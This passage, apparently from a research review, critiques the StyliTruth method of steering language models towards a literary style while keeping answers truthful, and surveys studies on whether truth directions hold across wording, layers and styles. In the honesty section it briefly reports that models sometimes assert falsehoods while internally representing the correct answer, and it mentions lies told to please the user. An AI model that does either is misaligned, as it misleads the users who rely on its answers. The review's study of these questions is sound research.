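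Even the paper's main example of an untruthful answer is doubtful. When asked which birds can add as well as humans, the model steered with DRESS begins "N neth erst been documented", apparently a garbled statement that nobody has documented such birds. The example omits the end of the answer, which says that birds' arithmetic does not match human precision. Shen and colleagues also present as accurate a StyliTruth answer that repeats the myth that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat.

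The Chinese instructions also asked the judge whether an answer was correct to some extent, while the English ones asked whether it was correct, so the 50.0% in Chinese and 38.9% in English are not directly comparable.

These results are good evidence that strong style steering makes answers worse. They are weaker evidence that it produces more false claims, because the main score combines truth with helpfulness and the judge may have marked garbled text as wrong.

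### What deflation removes

Deflation discards the part of the truth signal that lies in the style subspace. Shen and colleagues measure the loss as a share of the truth differences' total squared length:

δ = ‖ΔA_t V_s V_sᵀ‖² / ‖ΔA_t‖² ≈ K/d

They argue that this is negligible because K is much smaller than d. A random direction in d dimensions has, on average, K/d of its squared length in a K-dimensional subspace. The approximation assumes that the truth directions are no more aligned with the style subspace than random directions are.

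But their best setting was K = 64, and each head has 128 dimensions, so even under their own assumption, deflation removes K/d, or half, of the truth signal in the shared heads. The loss is probably larger, because they found that style and truth directions were significantly more aligned in those heads than in others (p = 0.01). That alignment was their reason for using deflation, and it conflicts with the assumption.

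The loss nevertheless seems to do little harm. The model gave 35 good answers out of 72 with K = 16 and 36 with K = 64, and the number hardly changed at K = 96, where the formula predicts a loss of three quarters. At K = 128, the style subspace fills the whole head, so P is zero and truth steering in the shared heads stops. The model still gave 30 good answers, compared with 23 without deflation, so about half of the benefit may come from not steering towards truth in heads that also carry style.

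It is also unclear why deflation helps truthfulness, because it leaves the style vectors unchanged. Suppose a head's truth direction has a cosine of −0.6 with its style direction. Adding 2 units of style lowers the truth reading by 1.2. If we then add 2 units of the original truth direction, truth ends up at +0.8, but style falls from 2 to 0.8. If we instead add 2 units of the deflated direction, style stays at 2, but truth reaches only +0.4. In this simple picture, deflation stops the truth edit from weakening style, but the style edit still lowers truth.

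One possible explanation is that, in heads where the cosine is positive, the original truth direction pushes the style further. Too strong a push garbles the text, so deflation would produce clearer answers by preventing the extra push. This would fit the results, since the version without deflation scored lower on truth and on the combined measure of style, fluency and meaning (0.110 against 0.155).

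As further evidence that deflation works, Shen and colleagues show that stylised and ordinary answers are clearly separated in the original truth subspace but overlap in the deflated one. The overlap mostly follows from how they built the deflated subspace, which is perpendicular to the main differences between those answers. The evidence also concerns only one attention head at a time. The layer next multiplies the head's output by a matrix that may not preserve right angles, and later layers can mix the style and truth edits again.

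Changing other parts of the method also made the results worse. For a version that used the same steering strength for every token, the paper's table gives 20.2% truthful and informative answers, though the combined score in the same row implies 29.2%. In another version, which steered for style in one pass and for truth in a second, the second pass raised the truth score only from 33.1% to 34.7% and removed nearly all of the style.

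### Side effects that perpendicular vectors cannot prevent

Some interference comes from the text rather than the vectors. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to adopt each of 13 styles, such as friendly or professional, and had another model compare the replies with neutral ones. On average, requesting one style significantly shifted 55.8% of the other styles by at least 10 percentage points. For example, when they asked Llama 3.1 8B to be friendly in everyday conversation, the judging model rated its reply more professional than the neutral one only 37.6% of the time.

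Cho and colleagues tried to correct such shifts with prompts, steering and further training. These methods often worked but commonly weakened the style the user had asked for. The researchers attribute this to choices of words and content that affect several styles at once. For example, the wording that makes a reply friendly can also make it less professional, and making two steering vectors perpendicular would not change that. Truth and literary style could be linked in the same way, since a character in an old novel is more likely to dodge a question about computers than to answer it.

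Steering a model towards a particular behaviour can also change its style. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) reports such changes in formality and other features of discourse. In one example, Llama's formality rating fell from 2 to 0, and its answer changed from a careful explanation to a joke about being perfect.

### Why a truth direction is not a store of facts

A truth direction comes from contrasting true and false answers on many subjects, so it mostly captures what the true answers have in common. Steering along it cannot give the model a specific fact it lacks, such as the year Tombaugh discovered Pluto. At best, steering makes the model more likely to use a fact it already has instead of repeating a misconception.

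Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, similarly distinguish honesty from knowledge, noting that models sometimes assert falsehoods while internally representing the right answer. Their steering improved honesty in six of seven models without retraining, as measured on MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from knowledge. A model that answers badly in Shakespearean English may likewise still represent the facts internally. One could check by leaving the style steering on and asking for the same facts as multiple-choice questions, or by using a probe to read the answers from the hidden states.

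The truth vectors in StyliTruth seem to repair the damage from style steering more than they make the model truthful in general. When Shen and colleagues turned style steering off, changing the strength of truth steering had little effect on the truth score. Truth steering helped only when style steering was strong.

It could do this partly by making the text plainer. TruthfulQA's answers are in ordinary prose, and the method pulls each token towards the average output for the truthful ones. With K = 64, this pull covers half of the dimensions in every truth head. In the Chinese test, StyliTruth's answers were in the intended style less often than DRESS's. Comparing the method with steering towards the average of all TruthfulQA answers, true and false, would show how much of the benefit depends on truth.

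In a post on the Alignment Forum, Mark Kurzeja and a coauthor caution that TruthfulQA might not measure truthfulness or factual accuracy. They describe an attempt to improve Google's Gemini by steering, which had largely negative results on this benchmark.

### Whether truth directions hold across styles

StyliTruth takes its truth directions from plain answers and applies them to text in a literary style. This works as intended only if the same directions separate true from false in both kinds of text. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently, but several studies have tested how stable truth directions are when the wording or the task changes.

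Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the form of true and false statements by adding typos, inverting the word order like Yoda in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each version, so a drop in accuracy could not be merely the result of using a probe trained on the original text. On the original statements, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B gave a random true statement a higher score than a random false one at least 96% of the time. The probes did worse as the text became less predictable to the model. Accuracy also fell after translation, even though the translations were not noticeably less predictable.

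The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a lack of knowledge does not explain it. But typos can destroy information, and machine translation can introduce errors. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are artificial and that natural rewording would be a better test. They did not test ordinary differences in register, such as the difference between legal prose and slang.

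Other results suggest that a fixed direction is even more fragile. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) takes an honesty direction found with the original TruthfulQA questions and tests it on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. The direction scored between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model, where 0.5 is chance. Replacing a few words gave almost the same scores as translating the question into another language and back. But these models had been trained on wrong answers, so the direction may differ from the truth directions of ordinary models.

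How well a truth probe works also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on the original statements but got nearly all the negated ones backwards. The early directions apparently tracked the wording along with the truth. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. StyliTruth's truth probes were also most accurate in the middle layers, which is encouraging, but negation changes a sentence much less than a switch to Shakespearean English does, so the result may not carry over to style.

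Poulis and colleagues also found that instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction, and that probes for simple facts transferred poorly to harder tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reconcile such results by proposing that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. Their probes transferred well across most of the five kinds of truth they tested, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, but failed on lies told to please the user. They also found that domain-specific directions steered the models more effectively than general ones. A direction that works for plain answers may therefore steer literary ones poorly, even if a more general direction exists.

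A direct test would need true and false answers to the same questions in both plain and Shakespearean styles, a full set of combinations that FOF-Bench lacked. Researchers could train a truth probe on the plain answers and apply it to the Shakespearean ones, then do the reverse. If each probe worked on its own style but failed on the other, the model would have separate truth directions for the two styles, and deflating a single truth subspace would not be enough.
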